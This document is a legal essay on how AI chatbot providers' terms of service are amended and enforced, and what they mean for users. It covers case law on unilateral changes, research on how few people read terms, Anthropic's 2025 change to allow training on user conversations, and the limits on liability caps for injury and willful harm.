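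A company has less basis for claiming that a user accepted new terms if the user never returns. Photobucket, a photo-hosting service, lost most of its users after it raised its fees in 2017, but it kept their photos, more than 13 billion of them according to Bloomberg Law's *Photobucket Can Arbitrate Some Claims in Biometric-Privacy Suit* (2026). In 2024 it emailed old account holders to ask whether they wanted to keep or delete their accounts. The links, even for deleting an account, led to new terms that included an arbitration clause and permission to derive biometric information from users' photos for AI purposes. Photobucket claimed this permission from anyone who did not opt out within 45 days, although it says it has not used it. Olshan's *Colorado Federal Court Allows Privacy and AI Training Claims to Proceed* reports that the plaintiffs alleged users had to either permit the use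 or lose their photos.

In March 2026 Judge Philip Brimmer, a federal judge in Colorado, went through the four plaintiffs one by one. The post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Photobucket's Attempted TOS Amendment Mostly Fails*, sets out the details:

| Plaintiff | Terms accepted | Last use | Wording on later changes | Did the 2024 terms apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Pierce | 2008 | 2014 | "Continued use" means acceptance | No |
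| Niki Hughes | 2006 | 2011 or earlier | Users should "periodically check the website" | Yes |
| Valerie Cumming | 2013 | 2013 or earlier | Users agree if they have "used the Site after the change" | No |
| Sean Hughes | None (appeared in Niki Hughes's photos) | Never | None | No |

Brimmer reasoned that nobody would say that leaving photos on a site for ten years counts as using it. Niki Hughes fared worse because Brimmer read the 2006 wording as a duty to keep looking for changes, and she admitted receiving the emails. Goldman found no meaningful difference between her position and Pierce's, since Pierce's terms also described regular review as important. Expecting someone to revisit a website for 13 years after abandoning it is hard to defend, and the Ninth Circuit rejected that same duty in *Douglas*.

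The rule about abandoned accounts matters more for AI because a person who stops using a chatbot may leave years of conversations behind. On Brimmer's reasoning, a later clause permitting new uses of those conversations would not take effect through "continued use", because the person had stopped using the service. Photobucket still gained time when the judge sent part of Niki Hughes's case to arbitration and paused everyone else's claims until the arbitration ends. The judge also limited the plaintiffs to remedies other than damages.

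### When the company's promise is illusory

A contract needs something of value from each side, which lawyers call consideration. In an arbitration agreement, this is usually each side's promise to arbitrate. If the company can withdraw its promise whenever it likes, it has arguably given nothing in return for the user's promise.

In *Harris v. Blockbuster* (2009), online customers of Blockbuster, the video rental chain, sued because Beacon, a Facebook feature, had shown their rentals to their friends. The customers had accepted Blockbuster's terms by clicking a box, and the terms required individual arbitration. Blockbuster could also change the terms "at its sole discretion" and "with or without notice," and changes took effect as soon as they were posted. A federal judge applying Texas law found the arbitration clause illusory and therefore unenforceable, because nothing prevented Blockbuster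 from changing it for disputes that had already arisen. Blockbuster had never tried to do that, but the judge held that having the power was enough to make the clause illusory.

The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and four other states, has taken a similar view of Maryland law. In *Johnson v. Continental Finance Company* (2025), a lender could change any term of its credit card agreement on "such notice" as the law required, and the court found that this did not meaningfully limit the lender. The court also stressed that other states may choose a different rule, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Fourth Circuit Finds Unilateral Change-in-Terms Provision Rendered the Arbitration Agreement Illusory* (2025) notes.

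The Fourth Circuit's *Kaitlyn Trimble v. Entrata, Inc* (2026) extended that reasoning to an ordinary website. Trimble paid her rent through a portal run by Entrata, a software company that charged her six "convenience fees" totaling $43.55. She sued, claiming that Entrata was an unlicensed collection agency. Before each payment, she had to tick a box accepting the linked terms. One clause bound users to the version in effect on the day they visited and added, "This Agreement may change from time to time."

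Entrata argued that Trimble controlled whether a change took effect, since it could not affect her unless she came back to the site. Two of the three judges disagreed, because Entrata posted its notices on the portal and visiting the portal meant accepting the current terms, so she could not read a change before it bound her. The two judges concluded that Entrata could escape its obligations at will, and they refused to send the case to arbitration.

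Judge Allison Rushing dissented. She read the clause as fixing the terms for each visit, so Entrata could change its promises about future payments but not past ones. Even if it could change both, she wrote, it remained bound until the customer returned, and Maryland law requires only that a promise bind for some appreciable time. She also cited a 2020 decision in which an Arizona court upheld Entrata's clause under Utah law. Her reading of the clause is more natural, but the majority's practical argument is stronger, because a tenant with rent due can hardly stay away from the payment page to avoid terms she has not seen.

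Companies can easily avoid the problem. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog calls a clause that permits changes without actual notice "a toxic provision for the entire TOS" and notes that Entrata could have formed a new contract with each payment. A promise of advance notice, with time to leave before the change takes effect, satisfied the concern in *Johnson*. OpenAI's 30 days' notice of changes that harm users comes close to meeting that standard. SpaceXSI's position is weaker if Texas law governs, because its terms combine a broad right to modify with arbitration as a fallback. Anthropic's US consumer terms have no arbitration clause for a court to strike out.

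It is less certain whether the same argument could defeat a liability cap. Arbitration clauses are vulnerable to it because Maryland courts look for a separate exchange of promises to arbitrate. A provider defending a cap could answer that the user received the service itself, which has value even if the company's other promises fail.

### A middle position

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, tried to state a general rule in its *Restatement of Consumer Contracts*, which its members approved in 2022. Restatements are not law, but judges often follow them. Under this one, a change to a continuing consumer contract takes effect only if the consumer receives reasonable notice of the new term and a reasonable chance to review it. The consumer must also be able to reject the new term and continue under the old one, and must know about that option. A consumer who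 does not reject the change by the deadline and continues the contract has accepted it.

The original contract may give users a right to leave instead of a right to keep the old term, provided that they can leave without unreasonable cost, loss of value or personal burden. A company must also propose changes in good faith and may not use them to undermine a promise that was part of the original bargain. Tile's email would probably have met the notice requirement, but it gave users no way to keep both the old arbitration terms and the app. The enforceability of the change would depend largely on whether giving up the app was an unreasonable loss for people who had bought a device that depended on it.

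### Harms that have already happened

Suppose Claude gives the subscriber with the lease her wrong answer in March, and in June Anthropic cuts the $100 minimum in its liability cap to $50. She sees the new terms and keeps using Claude. The new cap would plainly cover mistakes made from June onward, but under California law, which governs Anthropic's US consumer terms, it probably would not cover the one in March.

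In *Cobb v. Ironwood Country Club* (2015), members sued their golf club, and a few months later the club amended its bylaws to require arbitration. A California appeals court held that a party with a unilateral power to amend must use it in good faith and may not use it to impair rights the other side has already acquired. Users can still agree to give up such rights, and arbitration clauses often cover old disputes, as OpenAI's does. Such a clause sends the dispute to arbitration without reducing what the company owes, which may be why courts accept it more readily than they would a retroactive cap on liability.

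In *Tile*, the proposed class action was already under way when the company emailed its new terms, although Broad and Doe joined the case later. The Ninth Circuit left the arbitrator to decide which claims those terms covered. Judges are warier when a company seeks agreement from potential members of a pending class action. TEKsystems, a staffing firm, introduced an arbitration agreement during such a case and told employees that class actions were "inefficient" and likely "to enrich only attorneys." Proskauer's *Avery v. TEKsystems, Inc* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit upheld a lower court's refusal to enforce the agreement.

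Some companies promise not to apply changes retroactively. The legal commentary site Casemine reports that in March 2025 the Fourth Circuit enforced the latest version of a cable company's terms against customers in West Virginia, and that this version required notice of amendments and ruled out retroactive ones. Those limits answer most of the objection in *Blockbuster*.

### The FTC's warning

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, addressed retroactive changes in its blog post *AI (and other) Companies* (February 2024), about firms that want to train AI on data they collected under stricter promises. In the passages that The Trichordist's *@FTC to AI (and other) Companies* (2025) reproduces, the agency warned that it may be unfair or deceptive to loosen data practices and tell consumers only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to the terms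 or privacy policy. Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Guidelines on Using Consumer Data for New AI Projects* (2024) interprets this warning as requiring prominent notice and consent.

Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024) recounts that, two decades before this warning, the FTC charged Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program, with changing its privacy policy so that it could share customers' data without telling them. In some cases, public pressure has worked faster than enforcement. Andrews's *Why terms of service should be on your AI governance radar* describes how Zoom and Adobe clarified new terms after users feared that the companies would train AI on their content.

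The FTC's leadership and priorities have changed since 2024. In 2025 the agency deleted at least three posts about AI that staff wrote under its former chair, Lina Khan, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI*. Neither that article nor Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts* lists the warning about terms among the deleted posts, and the agency's archive still listed it in May 2026. The post was never a binding rule, so whether the FTC still acts on the idea behind it matters more than whether the post stays online.

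*A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) reports that the FTC has dropped cases based on how people might misuse AI but still pursues deception. In July 2026, the agency proposed a policy statement on AI companies that steer outputs toward undisclosed goals. A company could avoid deceiving users by disclosing such a goal, but not by burying the disclosure in its terms of service. The FTC (2026) took comments on the proposal until July 31.

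In August the FTC (2026) finalized orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which agreed to pay $930,000 in total. They had sold an advertising service that they said listened to people's conversations, and they claimed that consumers had opted in by accepting apps' terms. The service did not listen to anyone, but the FTC stated that clicking through mandatory terms would not have amounted to opt-in consent for something so invasive. Because the firms settled, no court ruled on that position.

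The FTC's warning concerns only data. Quietly lowering a liability cap might also be deceptive, but the FTC did not address that. Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act themselves, so a user who objects to a change has to rely on the agency to act or find a claim under state law.

### Changes under EU and UK law

In the EU, a company may be unable to rely on a clause that lets it change the terms, even if the user agreed to that clause. The annex to the 1993 Unfair Contract Terms Directive lists terms that courts may find unfair, including those that let a business alter the contract "without a valid reason which is specified in the contract" or change the product or service without a valid reason. The annex gives businesses more leeway to change the terms of contracts with no fixed end date, as long as they must give reasonable notice and the consumer is free to leave. A rolling chatbot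 subscription may well qualify.

Users' freedom to leave when terms change has to be real. In *RWE Vertrieb* (2013), a case about gas prices, the EU's Court of Justice required businesses to explain clearly why and how they would make a change, and told national judges to consider whether customers could actually switch. Germany's Federal Court of Justice went further in 2021, when it struck down a bank's clause that treated two months' silence as consent to almost any amendment. Clauses that infer agreement from continued use are open to similar objections.

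Article 19 of Directive 2019/770, on digital content and services, governs changes to the service itself. A provider can make changes beyond those needed to keep the service in working order only if the contract permits them and gives a valid reason. It must make the changes at no extra cost and inform the consumer clearly. If a change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the provider must give reasonable advance notice, and the consumer can leave free of charge within 30 days. This right to leave does not apply if the provider lets the consumer keep the old version at no extra cost. The rules also protect most people who provide only personal data instead of paying, so free chatbot users can rely on them.

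AI companies change models far more often than they change contracts. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed older models from ChatGPT overnight, then restored one of them, GPT-4o, for paying users after complaints. All six providers in Pandit and colleagues' study reserve the right to change the service without notice. That right is difficult to reconcile with Article 19 when a European consumer loses a model that was much better at the work they paid for. Under Article 19, the consumer can leave and recover payments for the unused period, but is not compensated for work that went wrong in the meantime.

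The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 keeps the older half of these rules, with nearly the same list of suspect change clauses and the same exception for contracts of indefinite length. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of global turnover for breaches of consumer law, including the use of unfair terms, without going to court first. The UK never adopted an equivalent of Article 19, which took effect in 2022, after Brexit. Paid digital content must still match its description and be of satisfactory quality after an update, but a British subscriber has no general right to leave when a permitted change makes the service less useful to them.

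### How Anthropic changed its terms in 2025

On August 28, 2025, Anthropic announced that it would start training its models on the conversations of consumers on free and paid plans who allowed it. It had previously not done so by default. Existing users had until September 28 to respond, and Anthropic later extended the deadline to October 8, 41 days after the announcement. Business customers kept their existing terms.

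When users opened Claude, Anthropic showed them a window headed "Updates to Consumer Terms and Policies" with a large "Accept" button. The window also had a switch below the button, in smaller type, that permitted training, which Anthropic had turned on by default. Users could postpone the decision by choosing "Not now," but after the deadline they had to decide before they could continue using Claude. Those who left the switch on also let Anthropic keep their data for up to five years instead of 30 days.

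Anthropic's process was a much stronger way to change a contract than Tile's email. Everyone who kept using Claude saw the notice and had to click, so Anthropic would not need to infer assent from ordinary use, although its own change clause would have allowed that. Users who never came back did not click, but Anthropic applied the training permission only to new or resumed conversations, so it largely avoided both Photobucket's problem and the retroactive change that the FTC had warned about. However, resuming an old conversation brought it under the new rule, and a user who added one question to a chat from 2024 might not have realized that.

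Setting the training switch to "on" by default is harder to defend. Someone who clicked "Accept" to get back to work agreed to the terms and to training at once, although they could have refused training and kept the account. Where a company relies on consent under EU data protection law, a preset switch is not enough, because the Court of Justice held in *Planet49* (2019) that a box ticked in advance does not show consent. The law also lets companies use data on other grounds, which have their own conditions. Users could turn the switch off later, but Anthropic could not remove their conversations from a model it had already trained.

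Users could refuse to let their data be used for training, but they could not keep the old contract, so anyone who rejected the new one had to stop using Claude. Under the *Restatement*, that would be acceptable only if they could leave without unreasonable cost, which is easier to show for a free user than for a subscriber who had paid for a year in advance.

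## Does anyone read the terms, and does it matter?

Everyone who kept using Claude after Anthropic's 2025 change had to click a button, but a court would not ask whether they had read the new terms. The usual defenses of standard terms assume more about users than the law requires of them. Some economists argue that a few careful readers keep the terms fair for everyone else, and some lawyers argue that people knowingly accept terms they have not read. Researchers have tested parts of both claims.

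### How few people read

The strongest evidence comes from records of what people did on their own computers. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) used the January 2007 browsing histories of a panel of US households, whose members had let a research company log every page they opened and how long they stayed on it. The study checked whether 45,091 people who had visited the websites of 66 software companies opened the license agreement, the contract that governs use of the program.

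In 120,545 visits to companies that sold software, visitors opened the license 55 times, or about once in 2,200 visits. Even among the 3,534 visitors who started to pay at some point in the month, only six (0.17%) opened it. That was the highest rate the researchers found among retail shoppers, however they defined a shopper. In the published version of the study, which covered 90 companies and 48,154 monthly visitors, Bakos and colleagues (2014) again found that one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the license.

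These figures probably overstate reading, because the researchers counted anyone who stayed on the license page for at least a second. They cover only licenses that shoppers could ignore, since the sample left out companies that made buyers click "I agree" at checkout, as chatbot providers often do. But requiring a click doesn't seem to increase reading, since Marotta-Wurgler and a colleague found in 2012 that it did not lead more people to engage with the terms.

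*The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2018) tested what people miss, which browsing records cannot show. The researchers invited 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Students could accept the privacy policy without opening it, and 74% did. They all had to pass through the terms of service, where the researchers had planted two clauses. One let NameDrop share data with the National Security Agency and employers, and the other required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Of the students, 93% accepted the terms and 98% missed the planted clauses.

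Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022), in *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, repeated the exercise with 500 Americans aged 50 and over. This time the terms required each user to give up a kidney within six months and pay for the surgery. Of the 500, 417 accepted, and four people mentioned the kidney when the researchers asked about concerns.

The people in these studies who had a document in front of them did not stay long:

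| Document | Who had it open | Time a full reading would take | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software license, 2007 | Shoppers who chose to open it | 8–10 minutes | 29 seconds |
| NameDrop terms | Undergraduates | 15–17 minutes | 14 seconds |
| NameDrop terms | Adults aged 50 and over | 16–27 minutes | 32 seconds |
| NameDrop privacy policy | The 112 older adults who chose to open it | 26–44 minutes | 24 seconds |

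The NameDrop studies inferred that participants had missed a clause if they didn't mention it in a written answer, a weakness that people who quote the studies tend to leave out. Some of the 83 older adults who refused the terms may have seen the kidney clause and not bothered to explain. Others may have taken it for a joke. The participants also thought they were testing a new website and could delete their accounts afterwards, so they had little reason to be careful. The reading times don't depend on any of this and are the more reliable result.

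The same project shows why surveys are a poor guide to how long people spend reading terms. The older participants said they had spent 12 or 13 minutes on the terms when they joined services such as Facebook, but they spent an average of 81 seconds on NameDrop's.

### How much there is to read

Skipping the documents may be a sensible use of time. In 2008, McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, calculated what it would cost Americans to read the privacy policy of every website they visited, once a year. They multiplied the time to read one policy by the number of different sites an average user visits. The median policy among 75 popular sites had 2,514 words, which takes ten minutes at 250 words a minute, and they estimated 1,462 sites a year. The answer is 244 hours per person, or 40 minutes a day, with a range from 181 to 304 hours. (Their conclusion gives 201 hours,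 and others have repeated that number, but 244 is the figure in their table and the one their arithmetic supports.)

The calculation models the time reading would take and contains no observations of people deciding whether to read. Its weakest input is the yearly number of sites, which McDonald and Cranor extrapolated from monthly data. It also leaves out terms of service and any time spent comparing companies. The larger problem for chatbots is that the total is irrelevant, since choosing between Claude and ChatGPT doesn't require reading 1,462 policies.

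Reading one AI company's policy is a smaller burden, though not a trivial one. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, collected 74 versions of AI providers' privacy policies. They averaged 3,346 words, about 13 minutes of reading, and xAI's averaged 5,646, or nearly 23 minutes. The median policy in 2025 required nearly a final-year college reading level, up about one school grade since 2023. Roughly three quarters of the sentences contained a vague word such as "might" or "sometimes," a slightly smaller share than in 2023. Many policies also referred readers to other documents. Anthropic had 24 help articles about privacy.

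Tao and colleagues found that these policies were 54% longer than the 2019 average for websites and apps. Part of that gap may be because privacy policies in general have been getting longer. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (Wagner, 2022) found that policies became longer and harder to read between 1996 and 2021, especially after new privacy laws meant to inform people took effect.

Companies put their liability caps in their terms of service, not their privacy policies, and the evidence on terms is thinner. *Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms* (2026) reports that the terms of most of the 13 platforms it covers require college-level reading. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of five AI providers as of November 2025. They did not measure length or difficulty, but they had trouble working out which documents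 applied. Google had a general policy on prohibited uses of generative AI and separate terms for developers, but no policy clearly labeled as Gemini's. The researchers concluded that users of AI systems "need to become legal experts."

Contracts that nobody reads can also change over time. Marotta-Wurgler and Robert Taylor compared 264 consumer software licenses from 2003 with their 2010 versions, in a study whose abstract Public Citizen reproduced. Over those seven years, 39% of the licenses materially changed in at least one term, and some changed in as many as fourteen. The average license became more favorable to the seller and several hundred words longer, but no easier to read.

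### Can a few careful readers protect everyone?

Shops compete on price even though most people don't compare prices closely, because enough customers do. In 1979 Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde extended that reasoning to contract terms. If a company cannot tell readers from non-readers, it has to offer everyone the same contract. If enough customers read it and walk away from bad terms, the lost sales cost more than the bad terms save, so the company writes good ones and the non-readers benefit too. Lawyers and judges have used this "informed minority" argument for decades to argue against regulating standard terms.

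Whether sellers have a reason to offer good terms depends on how many customers read them. Suppose a program sells for $100 and a year of free support costs the seller $20 a copy, roughly the ratio Bakos and colleagues derived from the support prices of several hundred software products. A seller that includes support keeps $80 from every customer. Without it, the seller keeps $100 from each customer who doesn't read the terms and loses all those who do. Offering support is therefore profitable only if at least 20% of customers read the terms. The researchers observed about 0.1%, or 1/200 of that share.

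The same calculation applies to a chatbot. If two subscribers in 1,000 read the terms and would leave over a bad one, a provider charging $20 a month gains from improving that term only if the improvement costs less than 4 cents per subscriber per month. Over a year, 4 cents a month would cover one $8,000 loss, like that of the subscriber whose chatbot misread her lease, for every 16,700 subscribers. If compensable losses on that scale are rarer than this, which only the providers have the data to check, even a tiny minority of readers could in principle push a provider to cover them.

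People might learn about terms without reading them, from reviews or the news. Bakos and colleagues checked whether their shoppers had visited 25 popular consumer and technology sites, and in 148,552 visits to software companies, only three shoppers had looked at a page with information about licenses. They added that a company's reputation may still restrain it. Something evidently does restrain companies, because an earlier study by Marotta-Wurgler of 647 software licenses found that nearly all were stricter than the rules that would apply without a contract, but not all went as far as the law allowed.

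Publicity has been better at getting AI companies to change some terms than others. Zoom and Adobe responded to fears about training data, which were easy to explain in a headline and concerned every customer on the day the terms changed. A liability cap matters only to people who have already lost money, and those people are scattered and mostly don't know each other. So it is not very surprising that the six providers Pandit and colleagues examined differed so little on liability.

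Better disclosure may not get more people to read the terms. Ben-Shahar (2008), in *The Myth of the "Opportunity to Read" in Contract Law*, argued against rules that merely give consumers a chance to read, and the browsing data support him, since shoppers ignored licenses no matter how easy they were to reach. The court decisions about gray text and link placement may therefore determine who has a contract without making anyone better informed.

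### Agreeing to terms unread

Karl Llewellyn, an American legal scholar, argued in 1960 that standard terms can bind customers who haven't read them. On his account, a customer who signs a standard form specifically agrees to a few things, such as the price and the kind of deal, and gives "blanket assent" to the rest, provided its terms are not unreasonable and don't undercut the main bargain. He thought customers know the small print exists and choose to trust that it contains nothing outrageous.

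This describes what people do better than the idea that they have considered each clause. It also explains why nobody thinks 417 people owe NameDrop a kidney. Llewellyn's condition rules out such a clause, which a rule based only on clicks would have trouble doing. Under the similar doctrine of reasonable expectations, some US courts refuse to enforce an obscure clause that an ordinary customer would not have anticipated.

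It is less clear whether people feel they have agreed. Wilkinson-Ryan writes in the *Iowa Law Review* that most people regard consent to boilerplate as less meaningful than consent to terms they negotiated, but also treat contracts as serious moral obligations.

For a chatbot, blanket assent would plausibly cover the warranty disclaimer, since most users have heard that these systems make mistakes. The case for extending it to Anthropic's indemnity, which applies regardless of fault, is much weaker. The $100 liability cap falls between the two. Many people would expect some limit on liability for a cheap subscription, but perhaps not one that leaves them to bear 98% of an $8,000 loss.

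Llewellyn's condition that terms not be unreasonable protects customers less when a whole industry uses the same wording. Judges tend to decide whether a term is unreasonable by looking at what is normal in the trade, and a harsh clause becomes normal once every provider adopts it. The condition therefore protects customers least when no provider offers them better terms.

### Terms worse than people expect

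In *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, Ayres and Schwartz focus on what customers believe a contract contains rather than on getting them to read it. If customers guess correctly, not reading does little harm. The danger is that they expect better terms than they have, which Ayres and Schwartz call "term optimism."

Ayres and Schwartz's remedy would require mass-market companies to survey their customers periodically about the terms they expect. A term at least as good as the median customer expected would be enforceable even if the company put it in the fine print. A worse term would be enforceable only if the company displayed it in a warning box that had a standard government border and listed the terms that matter most to consumers first. The rule would bar companies from including terms that customers already expected, so that they couldn't fill the box with trivia. When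 Ayres and Schwartz surveyed users about Facebook's terms, the users had correctly expected many of them, but a few were worse than they thought.

A short warning is more likely to be read than a long contract. Ayres and Schwartz recount that PC Pitstop hid an offer of a $1,000 prize in its software license, and four months passed before anyone claimed it. In a 2013 experiment described by Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, almost 80% of participants ticked a box without following the link to a privacy statement. Those who had the 451-word statement placed directly in front of them spent close to a minute on it, about half the time needed to read it all. That is still more attention than the NameDrop contracts received, and a warning box would be shorter than the statement.

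AI companies sometimes create the optimism. Davidson and colleagues point out that OpenAI's *Service Terms* say its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. In January 2026 the company launched ChatGPT Health and announced that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. Someone who signs up because of that announcement may well expect OpenAI to take more responsibility for the answers than its contract provides. Under Ayres and Schwartz's rule, the company would have to find out whether users expect this, and might then have to put the sentence about diagnosis in the box.

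Because the proposal relies on the median expectation, up to half of customers could expect better terms and get no warning. If users come to assume that every AI company disclaims everything, a company could enforce the harshest terms without mentioning them. A warning also doesn't help much if competitors offer the same terms. The subscriber with the lease might have read about the cap in a bright yellow box and signed up anyway, because the other chatbots had caps too.

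### What unread terms do after a loss

Many people first look at their contract after something has gone wrong, to find out what they can claim. By then it is too late to choose another company, but the terms can still affect whether they complain.

*Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) reports four studies of how people respond when a seller has deceived them into a contract. Once people discovered the deception, clauses they had skipped at signing discouraged them from complaining or taking legal action, even though the law often lets fraud victims escape the contract. Most contract scholars had assumed that fine print had little effect because nobody reads it. In separate experiments with residential leases, Furth-Matzkin found the same kind of effect for void clauses. Tenants who saw such a clause were much more likely to bear a cost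 that the law places on the landlord.

Wilkinson-Ryan's account of contracts as moral obligations suggests that people who find a clause that works against them tend to blame themselves for not reading it. They rarely know that a court might refuse to enforce it. Hoffman (2023), in *Defeating the Empire of Forms*, notes that many scholars believe standard forms are full of terms courts will not enforce. Customers have no easy way to tell which terms those are.

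A void term can therefore move losses without any judge applying it. Suppose 1,000 subscribers each have a valid claim for $8,000 and every court would reject the company's liability cap. If 600 of them read the cap and give up, the company pays $3.2 million instead of $8 million, and the other $4.8 million falls on users who never sued. The cap also costs the company almost nothing at sign-up, because the customers who might have objected did not read it then.

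Anthropic's and OpenAI's limits apply only as far as the law permits. That proviso makes the clause accurate for a lawyer, but a layperson learns from it only that part of the clause may not apply, and would have to research state law to find out which part.

Some scholars answer that companies write harsh terms to protect themselves from unreasonable customers, then treat reasonable ones better than the contract requires. That surely happens, and a refund often costs less than a dispute. But this leniency helps only people who ask for it, and the experiments suggest that the fine print stops some people from asking. The effect is probably weaker for very large losses, where people are more likely to see a lawyer who knows which clauses are unenforceable. It should matter most for losses in the hundreds or low thousands of dollars, which hurt the user but are too small to interest most lawyers.

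### Software that reads the terms

A language model can summarize a contract in seconds, which removes most of the cost that McDonald and Cranor calculated. *Demo: TOSense* (2025) presents a Chrome extension that answers users' questions about a website's terms, and an automated test of how reliable the answers are. Tao and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI have added AI tools to help people search their policies, and take this as a sign that the companies know how hard the documents are to use.

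Such tools address the right obstacle, since the 2014 version of the browsing study concluded that shoppers were kept uninformed by the difficulty of reading and understanding terms rather than of getting access to them. But a person who would not click a link to the terms may not ask a chatbot about them either. The informed minority would grow only if assistants checked contracts without being asked and steered their users toward better ones. If a fifth of subscribers delegated the choice this way, Schwartz and Wilde's mechanism might start to work, provided that some company offered better terms.

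Using Claude to learn what Anthropic's terms say is circular, because the terms require users to check its answers. Someone who asks about the liability cap has therefore agreed to read the cap. An accurate answer could also hurt the user in a later dispute, because the company could use a saved conversation in which Claude explained the arbitration clause as evidence that the user knew about it.

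The same conversation could help the user after a loss. The subscriber with the lease could ask whether a $120 cap would hold up in California and what she would need to show. An assistant that correctly told her the clause does not settle the matter might keep her from giving up. One that only repeated the clause would discourage her just as the fine print does, and she might find the assistant more convincing.

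## Which harms can terms not exclude?

Even if the user accepted the terms and any later changes to them are binding, a court would still consider what kind of loss the company wants to exclude. The law protects people more strongly against physical injury than against financial loss, and it is less willing to excuse deliberate harm than carelessness. The same $100 liability cap can therefore be void against one claim and valid against another.

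### Death and injury

In 1955, the steering on Helen Henningsen's new Plymouth failed ten days after delivery, and the car hit a wall. Her husband had signed a purchase order whose small print limited the maker's responsibility to replacing defective parts. Nearly every American carmaker used the same wording, so he could not have bought better terms elsewhere. New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to enforce the clause in *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), partly because of that uniformity.

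The American Law Institute made this a general rule in section 18 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). Disclaimers, waivers and limits on remedies "do not bar or reduce" a valid product liability claim for harm to persons caused by a new product. The comments leave open whether well-informed buyers with real bargaining power could accept less protection in return for some benefit, but nobody who signs up for a chatbot has that information and bargaining power.

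The harder question is whether a chatbot is a product. The *Restatement* defines products mainly as tangible goods and excludes services. Some courts have let claims about a chatbot app's design proceed as product claims, but have not treated the ideas it expresses the same way. If a court decides that the company sold a service, section 18 does not apply and the injured person must rely on other rules.

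Sales law has a similar gap. Section 2-719 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model sales law that nearly every state has adopted, makes it "prima facie unconscionable" to exclude compensation for personal injury caused by consumer goods, so a court will presume the exclusion is unfair unless the seller shows otherwise. The presumption does not apply to commercial losses. The section covers goods, though, and a subscription to a model running on the company's own servers does not fit that category well.

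For services, California courts start from *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963). Hugo Tunkl entered a university hospital in great pain and signed a form releasing it from liability for its staff's negligence. The state's Supreme Court held the release invalid because it affected the public interest. It described six typical features of such a contract, not all of which need to be present:

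- The business is of a type suited to public regulation.
- The service is important to the public and often a practical necessity.
- The company offers it to anyone who qualifies.
- The company has much greater bargaining strength.
- It uses a standard form and offers no option to pay more for protection against negligence.
- The customer's person or property comes under its control.

A chatbot clearly has the third, fourth and fifth features. A more expensive Claude plan raises the cap, but only to $1,200, which is hardly protection against negligence. Whether the service is a necessity is debatable. The argument for control is weakest when a person merely reads an answer and decides what to do, and much stronger when an agent operates the user's computer. California courts regularly uphold releases for gyms and recreational sports, which customers can easily avoid, so they may be more willing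 to uphold the terms of a chatbot used for amusement than those of one people rely on for medical questions.

Courts can also refuse to enforce unconscionable terms. California courts look for unfairness both in how the contract was made and in what it says, and more of one can make up for less of the other. In *Lhotka v. Geographic Expeditions* (2010), a 37-year-old man died of altitude sickness on a guided climb of Kilimanjaro. The tour company's form capped its liability at the price of the trip, $16,831, and made customers who sued pay its legal costs. An appeals court found the arbitration clause containing these terms unconscionable and refused to enforce it. Anthropic's terms also combine a price-based cap with an indemnity that covers attorneys' fees, but they do not require arbitration.

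British law reaches the same result through section 65 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015, under which a trader cannot use a consumer contract or notice to exclude or restrict liability for death or personal injury resulting from negligence. Courts do not need to weigh bargaining power or the importance of the service. Under the section, people also do not voluntarily accept a risk merely by agreeing to such a term or knowing about it, so a user who accepted "solely at your own risk" has not given up a claim just by doing so.

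In the EU, the annex to the Unfair Contract Terms Directive lists potentially unfair terms, starting with those that exclude or limit a business's liability for causing a consumer's death or injury. A company would find such a term hard to defend.

### Deliberate and grossly careless harm

California Civil Code section 1668 voids contracts that exempt people from responsibility for their own fraud, for "willful injury to the person or property of another," or for violating the law. In *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc.* (2025), a unanimous California Supreme Court held, in an opinion by Justice Goodwin Liu, that the section also applies to liability caps, even though a cap leaves the company with some liability.

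New England Country Foods sold a barbecue sauce through the grocery chain Trader Joe's and paid VanLaw to make it. According to the complaint, VanLaw secretly promised Trader Joe's that it would clone the sauce and sell it directly, and Trader Joe's ended its relationship with New England, which had begun in 1999. New England sought $6 million in lost profits and punitive damages. Its contract with VanLaw excluded lost profits and capped other damages at the larger of the two companies' gross revenues from the products over 24 months. A federal trial judge dismissed the suit, reasoning that section 1668 bars only complete exemptions from liability.

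Liu answered that the legislature did not mean to let parties negotiate "how much they are willing to pay to inflict willful injury." The statute covers attempts to escape responsibility "directly or indirectly," and a wrongdoer who pays less than another would have to pay has partly escaped. The court also refused an exception for businesses that had bargained over the clause. If a cap based on two years of revenue fails this test, so does a $100 cap in a form that nobody negotiated.

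Liu drew on older cases with liability limits much like those in AI companies' terms. In *Klein v. Asgrow Seed Co.* (1966), a seller advertised early-maturing tomato seeds although it knew that late-maturing plants were mixed in, and the buyers lost half a field. The seller had limited damages to the price of the seed, but the appeals court said such a limit would have been void. In *I.C.C. Metals v. Municipal Warehouse* (1980), a warehouse lost about $100,000 worth of indium and could not adequately explain its disappearance. New York's highest court ruled similarly, holding the warehouse liable for the full value despite a $50 limit on its receipt.

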